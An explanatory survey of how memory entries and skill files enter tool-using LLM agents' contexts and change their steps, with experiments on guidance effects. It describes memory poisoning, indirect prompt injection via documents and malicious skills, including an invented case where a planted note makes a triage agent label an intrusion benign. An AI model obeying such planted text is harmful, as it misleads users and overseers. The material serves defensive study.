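# Memory and skill injection in tool-using LLM agents: how injected guidance changes reasoning, and the security risks

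## Agents, tools, memory and skills

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text. An LLM agent is a system that uses an LLM to carry out a task. Software passes the model a request, performs the actions specified in the model's output, such as searching a database or editing a file, and returns the results until the model produces a final answer. Many agents also have memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions, and skills, which are written procedures for particular kinds of task.

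The agent's software selects some of the notes in memory and some of the procedures stored as skills, and places them in the model's context. The context is all the text the model reads before producing its next step: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, tool outputs, memories and skills. Injected guidance is any memory entry or skill text placed there to inform the agent's behaviour, whether helpful or hostile. It lets an agent remember a user's preferences or follow a company's procedure without retraining the model. It also gives attackers a route into the agent, because a false note or a harmful procedure reaches the model in the same way as a good one.

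### The agent loop

The core of an agent is a short cycle. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex, the coding agent of the company OpenAI:

1. The software assembles the context from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. It converts this text into tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words, and runs the model on them.
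3. The model produces new tokens. These may include written reasoning, and they lead either to a final answer or to a tool call, a structured request to run a function.
4. If there is a tool call, the software runs the function and appends the output to the context.
5. The model runs again on the longer context.
6. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

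The full record of one such run, with its reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final answer, is a trajectory.

Codex sends the whole history back to the model at every step. Each context therefore begins with an exact copy of the one before it, and a sentence that enters at step two is still there at step twenty. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so the history can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. To prevent this, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set threshold, a process called compaction.

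Much of the context comes from sources other than the user's messages. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of its file permissions, any settings from the developer, standing instructions from several files, and a note on the current working directory. Each item has a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) indicating how much weight the model should give it.

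Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the agent's choice at step *t* as

*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*)

Here *a*ₜ is the action, *o*ₜ is what the agent can observe (including the visible history), *m*ₜ is the material retrieved from memory, *Q* is the task, and π is the policy that turns these inputs into an action. A simple experiment can test the effect of injected guidance by keeping *o*ₜ and *Q* the same, changing *m*ₜ, and checking whether *a*ₜ changes. Small effects can grow because a different action at one step produces a different tool output, which becomes part of the next observation.

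### Kinds of memory

An agent's short-term memory is the context of the current session, and it disappears when the session ends. Long-term memory is stored outside the model, for instance in text files or a database, and the agent reads from it in later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, such as a preference or a policy. Experience memory records what the agent did in past tasks and the results, so that it can repeat a success or avoid a failure. Procedural memory holds reusable sequences of steps, which the agent loads when it meets a matching task.

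The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) instead classifies memory using terms from psychology, which it illustrates with an agent that handles customer returns. Each past return is an episodic record, the returns policy is semantic memory, the stored script for processing a return is procedural memory, and the current case is in working memory. Episodic and semantic memory correspond roughly to experiential and factual memory, respectively. Hu and colleagues put skills under experiential memory, along with stored cases and general strategies, and rank the three by how far each abstracts from the original run.

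Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the most damaging type for an attacker to alter, because it governs what the agent executes, while facts and past cases only inform its reasoning. The difference is one of degree, since a single stored fact can settle a decision that depends on it.

Every long-term memory needs a way to write entries and a way to retrieve them, and Dash and colleagues argue that the security problem arises between these two steps. Agents build their memories partly from web pages, emails, documents and tool outputs, but current systems have no robust way to keep track of an entry's provenance, or where it came from. When an agent retrieves the entry into its context in a later session, it treats the entry as trusted knowledge, even if the source was a stranger's web page.

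### What a skill adds to a tool or a prompt

The Agent Skills format defines a skill as a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions for a task. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex.

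Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) likens writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Its main example is a skill for PDF documents. The SKILL.md file gives general directions, a second file covers filling in forms, and a ready-made Python script extracts the form fields. The agent can run the script without loading the code or the PDF into its context, so the model receives only the output.

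A tool is narrower than a skill. It performs one operation, such as a web search, and contains no decisions about when to use it or what to do next. A prompt template is fixed text inserted into the context. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill by four parts that a template lacks or has only in part: a condition for when the skill applies, a procedure, a condition for when it has finished, and an interface through which the agent or another program can call it. According to Anthropic's *Skills explained* (2025), a connection to a tool gives the model access to data, and a skill supplies the method for working with that data. A skill also remains available in every conversation, whereas an ordinary prompt lasts for only one.

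The SKILL.md format implements this definition loosely. It requires only two metadata fields, the name and the description. The description serves as the applicability condition, and the model decides from its wording whether a skill fits the request. No required field states when the skill has finished. Li and colleagues add that no mechanism checks whether the instructions stay within the scope of the description. Once loaded, a skill's instructions are prose in the context, much like a pasted template.

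Developers still have good reason to use skills. Jiang and colleagues cite the SkillsBench benchmark, where human-curated skills raised agents' pass rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a programmer can fix the command in advance and send the user's input separately, as a parameter, so the database engine will never run the input as a command, whatever it contains. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that an LLM has no equivalent separation. The model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and instructions and data are both tokens. Role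 labels mark where each part begins and ends, but the model has to be trained to follow them, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this observation into a proof. Before processing a token, a model converts it into a vector, a list of numbers. Standard models use one conversion table for all text, so the word "delete" gets the same vector in a developer's instruction and in a web page. Pant and colleagues ask how well any test could work out, from the model's internal representations, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

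*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two sets of representations are, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible test for telling the two sets apart is wrong in 5 per cent of cases.

Pant and colleagues show that no method working purely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee that decisions with consequences (refusing a request, authorising a tool call, writing to memory) stay the same when an attacker rewrites the same content in a different encoding. This is a modest requirement, since a model could meet it and still obey every plainly worded command it finds in a web page. Full protection would include this requirement, so these methods cannot guarantee full protection either.

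Trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap in the vectors of single tokens, but Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the overlap persists deeper in the network, where position and surrounding text have changed each vector. Their proof also does not establish how often a given model will fail in practice, and it does not apply to systems in which a separate program decides which tool calls may run.

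Measurements on trained models suggest that the overlap is real. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal state to estimate which role the model assigns to each token. The training data was identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. In a conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b, the probes' estimates depended more on the style of the text than on its tags. They gave the model's reasoning text an 85 per cent probability of being reasoning with correct tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent with the whole conversation inside user tags. In the last case, the probability of the user role was only 2 per cent.

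Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak secret data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes measured the least role confusion to 70 per cent where they measured the most.

Developers can make the boundary between instructions and data clearer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself by rotating the vectors of data tokens so that they differ from those of instruction tokens. The resulting models separated instructions from data better and resisted more injections on benchmarks, with no loss of performance. However, someone must still decide which text counts as data, and this is awkward for skills. A skill consists of instructions, so labelling it as data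 would defeat its purpose, while labelling it as instructions would give a malicious skill full authority.

### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the text through the user's channel, for example as a chat message that imitates the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the text where the agent will read it, such as in a web page, an email or a shared file. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a command in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's system will pass it to an LLM for scoring.

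An ordinary injection works only while its text is in the context, so the attacker has to get the text in front of the agent again in each new session. Memory poisoning removes this need by causing the agent to store the attacker's content and retrieve it in later sessions. Dash and colleagues point out that one successful write is enough to start the attack, although it still depends on a later session retrieving the entry and acting on it. The stored content can be a false statement of fact instead of a command, which leaves a filter that searches for suspicious instructions with little to detect.

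### An example: labelling a security alert

In an invented example, a company uses an agent to label security alerts as "malicious" or "benign". The agent has two tools, a log search and a host lookup that returns a computer's purpose and owner. It has one triage skill, with instructions to look up the host, search the logs around the time of the alert, and label the alert malicious if no approved work explains the activity. Its memory contains one entry, "alerts from host X are routine maintenance".

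The agent receives an alert that someone created a new administrator account on host X at 02:10. The table shows how the run might go with and without the memory entry.

| Step | Without the memory entry | With the memory entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Context | System prompt, tool descriptions, triage skill and alert | The same, plus the memory entry |
| 2. Reasoning | A new administrator account at night needs an explanation | Maintenance probably explains the new account |
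| 3. Host lookup | Host X is a payroll server run by the IT department | The same output |
| 4. Log search | The login came from an unfamiliar address outside the company | The agent skips the search |
| 5. Reasoning | No approved work accounts for this login | The IT department runs the server, which fits routine maintenance |
| 6. Label | Malicious | Benign |

The alert, tools, skill and logs are the same in both runs. The entry changed which evidence the agent gathered, and that evidence led to the label. The agent could also search the logs and still answer "benign" because it assumed the outside address was a contractor's, or it could find the login and disregard the entry. Only the trajectory shows which of these happened, because the final label does not show whether the agent searched the logs.

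An analyst may also have written the entry in good faith after weeks of false alarms from host X, in which case it saves work on most nights but fails on this one. An attacker preparing to break into the payroll server could have planted the same sentence, and the model would read the same tokens in either case.

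## How memory entries and skills enter the context

A stored note has no effect on an agent until software copies it into the context. The agent's next action then follows

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *x*ₜ, ρ(*x*ₜ))

Here *x*ₜ is the context without the injected guidance (the system prompt, the user's request and the history of the run so far). The function ρ picks entries from the store and formats them as text. The model's probability distribution over possible next actions is π, and ~ means the agent draws its action from that distribution. This formula is adapted from Hu and colleagues, with the retrieval step written out so ρ(*x*ₜ) replaces *m*ₜ.

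Retrieval does not always pick the same entries. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Makes Skillful*, allow for this in their description of SkeMex, a medical agent that stores its experience as skills:

π(*a* | *s*, *M*) = Σₘ μ(*m* | *s*, *M*) · *p*(*a* | *s*, *m*)

*M* is the whole store, *s* is the current situation, and *m* is one possible selection from the store. μ is the probability that retrieval selects *m*, and *p* is the probability that the model then takes action *a*. Suppose the maintenance note about host X reaches the context in 60 per cent of runs, and the agent skips the log search in 70 per cent of runs with the note and 10 per cent of runs without it. The agent then skips the search in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46 per cent of all runs. A developer can lower that figure by making the note less likely to appear or the model less likely to act on it.

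### Five ways to place memory

The simplest design puts every entry in the context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with CLAUDE.md files, which hold standing instructions for a project. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the software gathers these files from the working directory and every directory above it, joins them, and loads each one in full up to 4 MiB. This design has no retrieval step that could miss a relevant line. However, every line uses tokens in every session, and Anthropic advises users to keep each file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably.

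Another design takes a snapshot of memory when the session starts. Dash and colleagues describe how Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, copies its stored memory into the system prompt at that point and leaves the copy unchanged. An entry that the agent writes during a session therefore appears in the system prompt only in the next session. Hermes also condenses its memory when it reaches 2,200 characters, or roughly 350 words.

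Claude Code loads a partial snapshot of the agent's notes to itself into the context. An index file, MEMORY.md, has one line per memory, and the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first. The details are in separate files, which the model opens with its ordinary file tools when it needs them. Index lines beyond the limit stay on disk, so the context may omit some memories entirely.

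Larger stores need a way to choose. Many assistants rank entries by their similarity to the user's message, as Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, explain with the example of Mem0, a separate memory manager that works alongside an assistant. A small model first converts each text into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity then compares the query vector *q* with an entry vector *e*:

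cos(*q*, *e*) = (*q* · *e*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*e*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match.

This invented example uses embeddings of three numbers, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. The query "new administrator account on host X" has the vector (2, 1, 2), which has length 3.

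| Memory entry | Vector | Product with query | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from host X are routine maintenance | (2, 2, 1) | 8 | 3 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| Every new administrator account needs a change ticket | (0, 3, 4) | 11 | 5 | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| The analyst prefers short reports | (4, 0, −3) | 2 | 5 | 2/15 = 0.13 |

An agent that retrieves only the top entry gets the maintenance note and misses the entry that might have led it to look for a change ticket. Similarity measures how well two texts match in subject, so a false note about host X can match as well as a true one.

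SkeMex therefore adds utility and recency to the ranking, with weights of 0.4 for similarity, 0.4 for utility and 0.2 for recency. Utility is a running estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much a skill has helped in earlier cases. In the example, suppose both top entries have a recency of 0.5, while the maintenance note has a utility of 0.2 and the ticket rule 0.9. The maintenance note then scores 0.54 and the ticket rule 0.75, which reverses their order. When Sun and colleagues went back to ranking by similarity alone, the average score on five medical benchmarks fell by 5.58 points with DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 6.26 points with Qwen3.6-Plus. The utility estimate needs feedback, which the benchmarks supply, but an agent in ordinary use often never learns whether its answer was right.

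A second model can also read the request and a list of entries, then return those it classifies as relevant. SkeMex uses a limited version of this design. An LLM assigns each case to a clinical category, such as differential diagnosis or treatment planning, and the software then drops task-specific skills from other categories before ranking the rest. A model can recognise a relevant entry even when its wording is far from the query's. But each selection requires an extra model call, and a selector that reads stored text can mistake data for instructions, just as the agent can.

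The remaining design retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. In OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant, this tool is named memory_search. This design keeps irrelevant notes out of the context, but the model has to decide to search before it can see whether a useful memory exists. It also gives a planted entry fewer chances to influence the agent, and Dash and colleagues found that poisoned entries influenced later sessions far less often in OpenClaw than in Hermes.

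### Three levels of loading for skills

Skills use a mixture of these designs. A short description of each skill is in the context from the start, and the rest loads on demand. Anthropic's developer documentation sets out three levels:

| Level | What loads | When | Cost in tokens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name and description of every installed skill | At the start of the session | About 100 per skill | The software, automatically |
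| 2 | Body of SKILL.md | When the skill fits a request | Under 5,000 | The model, or the user by naming the skill |
| 3 | Other files in the folder | When SKILL.md refers to them and the task needs them | None until the model opens a file; for a script, only its output | The model, following SKILL.md |

For example, when a user asks for a summary of a PDF, a model with Anthropic's PDF skill reads SKILL.md but not the file on filling in forms, because the request does not involve a form.

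Li and colleagues write the choice at level 2 as a function *r*(*q*, *mᵢ*), where *q* is the request and *mᵢ* is the name and description of skill *i*. The function equals 1 if the skill is relevant to the request and 0 if not. Because the model judges relevance from the description, a skill's author can influence when the skill loads, which is useful to both honest developers and attackers.

For an agent with 84 skills, level 1 takes about 8,400 tokens, whereas loading every SKILL.md body could take up to 420,000. But Crosley's *The Skills My Agent Could Not See* describes a Claude Code installation where the descriptions of 84 skills had outgrown a shared character budget. Five skills reached the model as names without descriptions, so it had no basis for choosing them, and the software gave no warning. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also cuts off each skill's entry in the list at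 1,536 characters.

Developers can change who chooses a skill at level 2. One setting in Claude Code removes a skill's description from the context and lets only the user start it. Anthropic recommends this setting for actions with side effects, such as deploying software. Another setting hides the skill from the user's menu and leaves the choice to the model. A developer can also give a skill to a subagent, a helper agent with its own context. The software then loads the skill's full instructions at the start and skips the selection step.

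Skill text appears in different places depending on the product and version. Anthropic describes skill names and descriptions as part of the system prompt, but *Inside Claude Code Skills* (2025) found that Claude Code lists them in the definition of a tool named Skill. When the model calls this tool to load a skill, the body of SKILL.md enters the main conversation.

### Text that stays and text that returns at each step

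Once Claude Code loads a skill, the skill's instructions stay in the conversation as a single message. In the formula, the text moves from ρ(*x*ₜ) into *x*ₜ₊₁ and becomes part of the history for every later step. Claude Code does not reread the file on later turns. If the model calls the same skill again and the text is unchanged, Claude Code adds a short note that the skill is already loaded.

SkeMex keeps its guidance out of the history. The software selects up to six skills once, at the start of a case, and holds them separately from the conversation. Before each step it builds a new prompt from the system instructions, the history, the original request and the skill block. After the step, it saves the model's output and any tool result to the history but leaves the skill block out. The action at step *t* therefore follows

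*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *x*ₜ, ρ(*x*₀))

where *x*₀ is the context at the start of the case. Sun and colleagues chose to retrieve only once because repeated searches add delay and frequent changes to the context can make the agent's reasoning less consistent. Keeping the block out of the history prevents copies from piling up. It does not make the block free, since the model still processes those tokens at every step.

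SkeMex and Claude Code handle long runs similarly. When the history in SkeMex nears its limit, the software shortens older tool outputs in the prompt, but it keeps skills outside the history and adds them again at every step. After compaction, Claude Code restores the original text of skills, starting with the most recently used, up to the first 5,000 tokens of each and 25,000 tokens in total. Five long skills fill this budget, and less recently used ones drop out. Claude Code also rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk and, according to Anthropic, restores up to five recently modified files that the agent had read or edited.

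Guidance can therefore stay in the context longer than the evidence the agent gathers. After compaction, the context may still contain a triage skill word for word but only a summary of the log lines the agent found an hour earlier. If the skill is wrong, the agent has less of the original evidence to help it notice the error.

### Apparent authority

Hermes places memory in the system prompt, which carries the highest-priority role label. Claude Code sends CLAUDE.md as a user message immediately after the system prompt, and Anthropic describes the file's contents as "context, not enforced configuration". The same sentence would therefore carry a different role label in each agent. However, Ye and colleagues found that a text's style can affect the model more than its role tags do.

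An instruction's position in the context is also a weak guide to its priority. Claude Code loads a user's personal rules into the context before the current project's rules. In September 2026, Anthropic said this order gave project rules higher priority. By late November, it warned instead that neither set overrides the other and that the model may follow either when they conflict.

The text around an entry can also change how the model interprets it. For example, "Alerts from host X are routine maintenance" looks like an established fact under the heading "Environment" but like a claim to check under "Unverified note from an email". SkeMex presents its skills as references with conditions for their use, so the model can ignore or override them. Claude Code records when the agent last wrote a memory file, so the model can see how old a note is, although the date doesn't show where the information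 came from.

Skills usually enter the context without any such caution. Li and colleagues point out that nothing marks a skill's text as untrusted, and that when a skill conflicts with the user's request, the outcome depends on the model and the software around it. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, add that models typically treat every line of a skill as an instruction. In Claude Code, a skill can also list tools that the agent may use without asking the user. This permission ends with the user's next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation.

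### What a log can show

When an agent retrieves memory or a skill through a tool, the trajectory includes the retrieval. If OpenClaw searches its memory, the query and results appear there, as do the command and returned text when an agent opens a SKILL.md file. A snapshot is already in the context when the run begins, so the trajectory has no retrieval event for it. To see what it contained, an investigator needs a saved copy of the full context or a separate record of what the software loaded. The same is true of SkeMex, where the conversation history does not contain the skill text that shaped each step.

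Users have a similar problem, since much of what Claude Code loads never appears on their screen. Its /context command lists the memory files in the current session, and a hook (a program that runs automatically at a set point) can log which instruction files loaded, when and why. Neither covers the code of a script inside a skill, so a trajectory may show that the script ran and what it printed, but not what else it did.

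A complete log of the context shows only that the text was available to the model. SkeMex also prompts the model to name any skill that influences its reasoning. After the case, another model call reads the trajectory and classifies each skill as adopted, ignored or harmful. These steps catch influence that appears in the reasoning or the actions, but a note can also influence a decision without the model mentioning it.

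## How injected guidance changes the steps an agent takes

A log can show that a note or skill was in the context, but only matched runs with and without it show what difference it made. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, made this comparison with honest guidance drawn from agents' own earlier runs. (Their lead author, Zhiyuan Jiang, is not the Yanna Jiang who led *SoK*.)

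### The same experience in two forms

The agent worked on each task with no guidance, with workflow memory, or with a skill. Workflow memory consisted of cleaned records of five earlier runs, which the software added to the task instructions. For the skill, a model condensed the same five runs into a SKILL.md file, which the agent could open during the task.

Jiang and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The tasks were mostly command-line work, and automatic tests checked the results. The researchers chose tasks that the agents solved only some of the time, where guidance could plausibly make a difference. They assembled 528 matched sets from 8,135 trial records, and each set had one run per condition on the same task.

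Agents succeeded in 59.1 per cent of these runs with no guidance, 55.9 per cent with workflow memory and 61.9 per cent with a skill. Skills beat workflow memory by 6.06 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 11.36. They beat no guidance by 2.84 points, with an interval from −2.27 to 7.95, so they may have had no overall benefit. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the 528 sets cover only 88 tasks, each at six mixtures of successful and failed source runs, and results for the same task tend to be correlated.

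Workflow memory was in the context from the first step, while the body of a skill loaded only if the agent opened it. Part of the six-point gap may come from this difference in loading.

### Procedural anchoring

An LLM judge compared the three runs in each set and labelled how the guidance had worked. It classed 65.7 per cent of skill cases as procedural anchoring, where the skill gave the agent a usable order of steps, sequence of tools or set of checks. Only 4.5 per cent were explicit knowledge injection, where the skill supplied a fact the agent lacked. In the remaining cases, the skill warned of a pitfall, had no meaningful use or made the run worse.

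One task was to speed up a web shop. Its checkout needed a user record, settings and a user profile, and could request the profile only after the user record arrived. The tests required a response within 800 milliseconds and real calls to an outside service.

- With no guidance, the checkout answered in 7 milliseconds, and the test failed it for apparently bypassing the service.
- With workflow memory, the agent requested the user record and settings together but waited for both before requesting the profile. The checkout took 915 milliseconds.
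- The skill advised starting a dependent request as soon as the data it needs arrives. The agent did so, timed the result at about 712 milliseconds, and passed all 11 tests.

The model could presumably have written any of these versions unaided. The skill settled the order of the requests.

The judge also assigned every run to one of twelve modes, three for success and nine for failure. The failure modes show where the guidance made a difference:

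| Failure mode (% of runs) | No guidance | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or setup failure | 5.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Output in the wrong format | 7.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Background service mishandled | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Corrupted shell code | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Wrong algorithm or logic | 8.3 | 11.0 | 7.4 |
| Work checked without running it | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.7 |
| Ran out of time | 1.7 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
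| Skill misapplied or ignored | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Capability or safety limit | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Skills nearly eliminated setup failures but barely reduced logic errors or inadequate checking. They also introduced a new kind of failure, in which the agent applied a plausible procedure mechanically or missed a condition in it. Workflow memory more often led to timeouts, probably because the records preserved dead ends and long explorations.

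Guidance can lengthen a run. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, expert skills added an average of 3.37 commands per task, and 12.88 on the eight tasks that agents solved only with skills. Agents often used the extra commands to improve a weak solution. The extra commands did not correct a misread task, because agents based their own checks on the same misreading and their wrong solutions passed.

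An agent can also follow a skill less reliably during a long run. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.4-mini completed a code audit in 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of context, but in only 3 of 10 with about 299,000, though the task and required checks were the same.

Other evidence also indicates that missing facts are seldom the main problem. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tested standing instruction files such as CLAUDE.md in 288 coding runs and found no measurable effect on correctness. The agents failed at writing the code, and giving them more information about the project did not help.

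However, procedure and knowledge are hard to separate. On 26 command-line tasks, Gemini succeeded in 50.0 per cent of runs with no guidance, 47.7 per cent with a short plan based only on the task instructions, and 79.2 per cent with a skill. A plan alone was not enough, so the skill must have contained something from the earlier runs, such as a workaround for a missing package. A judge could reasonably classify such a workaround as either procedure or knowledge.

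### Skills written from failed runs

Jiang and colleagues varied how many of the five source runs had succeeded. The table gives Codex's success rates on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. With no guidance, Codex scored 59 per cent.

| Source runs | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successful | 45% | 75% |
| 4 successful, 1 failed | 40% | 73% |
| 3 successful, 2 failed | 42% | 78% |
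| 2 successful, 3 failed | 37% | 68% |
| 1 successful, 4 failed | 27% | 71% |
| 5 failed | 28% | 52% |

Codex scored 52 per cent with a bad skill and 59 per cent with none, whereas an agent that discarded wrong guidance would score about the same in both cases. The difference is 12 runs in 155, which could be chance. But on all three benchmarks, both agents also scored lower with skills written only from failures than with no guidance, by 2 to 11 points.

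Part of the reason is that the template asked for ordered steps, but five failed runs may contain no complete sequence that works. The agent then received a confidently worded procedure that had never succeeded. It may not have followed every step uncritically, since reading a useless skill also takes time, but the result shows that it could not reliably protect itself from bad advice.

Agents scored higher when the skill's writer knew which source runs had succeeded. With three successful and two failed runs, Codex scored 78 per cent when the writer knew the outcomes and 59 per cent when it did not, which was no better than with no guidance. Gemini's results are harder to interpret, because withholding the outcomes cut its score from 79 to 42 per cent even when all five runs had succeeded and the writer had no failures to mistake for successes.

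Raw workflows from successful runs lowered Codex's score on Terminal-Bench 2 but raised its score on Terminal-Bench Pro from 54 to 73 per cent. They also raised Gemini's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 50 to 62 per cent.

A skill written from a successful run can also make an agent perform worse. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns its own successful runs into skills. On a heating-control task, the agent's success rate fell from 80 to 20 per cent when it used the skill it had written. The skill repeated a calibration routine that had suited the noise in one simulation but sometimes produced unstable settings in later runs. On a cruise-control task, another skill written this way raised success from 40 to 100 per cent. Each figure comes from only five runs.

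### Larger skill libraries

The tests so far gave the agent one relevant skill. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues put the right skills for a task into a pool with unrelated or similar ones and let the agent choose while it worked. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, average precision, the share of the skills an agent opened that the benchmark listed as right for the task, fell from 29.6 to 3.3 per cent. Task success changed little, from 36.4 to 39.3 per cent.

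The agents were better at choosing skills than these figures suggest. When they only had to name the useful skills, precision fell from 70.0 to 63.7 per cent. When doing the task, they opened many more. In pools with random distractors, Gemini's precision was 7.1 per cent with 10 skills, 3.6 with 20, 1.4 with 50 and 0.7 with 100. It fell in proportion to the size of the pool, as it would if Gemini usually looked through every skill. Gemini would then still have opened the right one, which helps explain why success held steady. Related skills may also have helped.

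The experiment had no condition without skills, so the success rate could also have been flat because the agents were mostly solving the tasks unaided. Either way, an agent that opens dozens of skills reads many authors' instructions, most of which are irrelevant to its task.

*EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested skill libraries that grow over time. Codex with GPT-5 solved 18.9 per cent of 148 business tasks both when it had only the skills relevant to each task and when it had the whole library. Yet across the paper's tests, performance on earlier tasks fell by 13.8 per cent as skills accumulated. An agent's overall score can therefore stay steady while it gets worse at tasks it used to handle.

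The steady score is also weak evidence that large libraries are harmless, because GPT-5 opened almost none of the available skills. When Ke and colleagues automatically tuned the agent's instructions, it opened 31 per cent of the skills and solved 23.0 per cent of the tasks.

Removing skills may improve an agent's results. *CODESKILL* (2026) merged and dropped overlapping skills, cutting a library from 1,252 skills to 676, and the average pass rate on coding tasks rose. The cause could be less repetition, fewer contradictions or better wording in the merged skills.

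### Separating memory from skills

Memory and skills can both supply a procedure, so researchers cannot tell which one helped if an experiment leaves memory on. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate the two. It runs each task with no skill, with a skill chosen by a person, and with a library from which the agent must choose, each with memory off and on. The design covers 11 models in four agent systems. It has no results yet, and its four tasks will limit how far any findings generalise.

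Lin and colleagues tested the agent with memory off and with memory on, using 100 runs for each condition. Human-written skills were available in both. The agent attempted each problem, received feedback from the automatic tests, and then tried again in a fresh environment.

| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 48% | 64% |
| After feedback | 60% | 74% |
| Steps in first attempt | 12.7 | 11.4 |
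| Time for first attempt | 419 seconds | 348 seconds |

Memory made the first attempt more successful and shorter. However, the agent worked through several versions of each task in sequence, which is close to the best case for memory because each problem closely resembles the last. The agent could carry over lessons, including those from the test feedback, though its instructions forbade storing answers. Differences in set-up may also matter. In the main experiment, the same agent with human-written skills scored 72 per cent on these problems, higher than both first-attempt scores here.

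The benefit is less consistent elsewhere. Ke and colleagues tested several memory methods as an agent's set of tools grew. On 454 business tasks, the pass rate was 30.2 per cent without memory, 33.0 per cent with raw records of past runs, and 38.6 per cent with MemToolAgent, a method that organises past experience. This fits the finding that condensed experience works better than full records. But on a second set of 63 tasks, both methods lowered the pass rate, from 12.2 per cent without memory to 7.9 per cent with raw records and 10.1 per cent with MemToolAgent.

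### Gains and regressions

An average can rise while the agent starts failing tasks that it used to solve. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, therefore count the changes in each direction. A gain is a task that the agent fails without skills and solves with them, and a regression is the reverse. With *G* gains and *R* regressions among *N* tasks, the change in the pass rate is

Δ = (*G* − *R*) / *N*

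Three agents each did 486 office tasks four times, once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs. Each agent's three libraries came from the same analysis of its past failures but were written using different methods. The table shows Claude Code's results on 94 questions about financial documents.

| Library written with | Gains | Regressions | Change in pass rate |
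|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's method | 10 | 2 | +8.5 points |
| Tank and Nama's method | 11 | 4 | +7.4 points |
| OpenAI's method | 12 | 7 | +5.3 points |

The library with the fewest gains performed best overall because it caused the fewest regressions. Every library caused some regressions. Over all agents, tasks and libraries, Tank and Nama counted 553 gains and 324 regressions, so regressions cancelled 59 per cent of the gains. Only three of the 18 comparisons against using no skills remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, all for Claude Code on spreadsheets.

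Tank and Nama then traced the 81 regressions on the financial questions. In 59 of them, the agent opened a skill and then misread its input. One question required the agent to find the difference between two years' spending. Without skills, it correctly calculated 549 − 407 = 142. With skills, it followed a navigation procedure to the wrong figure, 949, and got 542 after subtracting 407 correctly.

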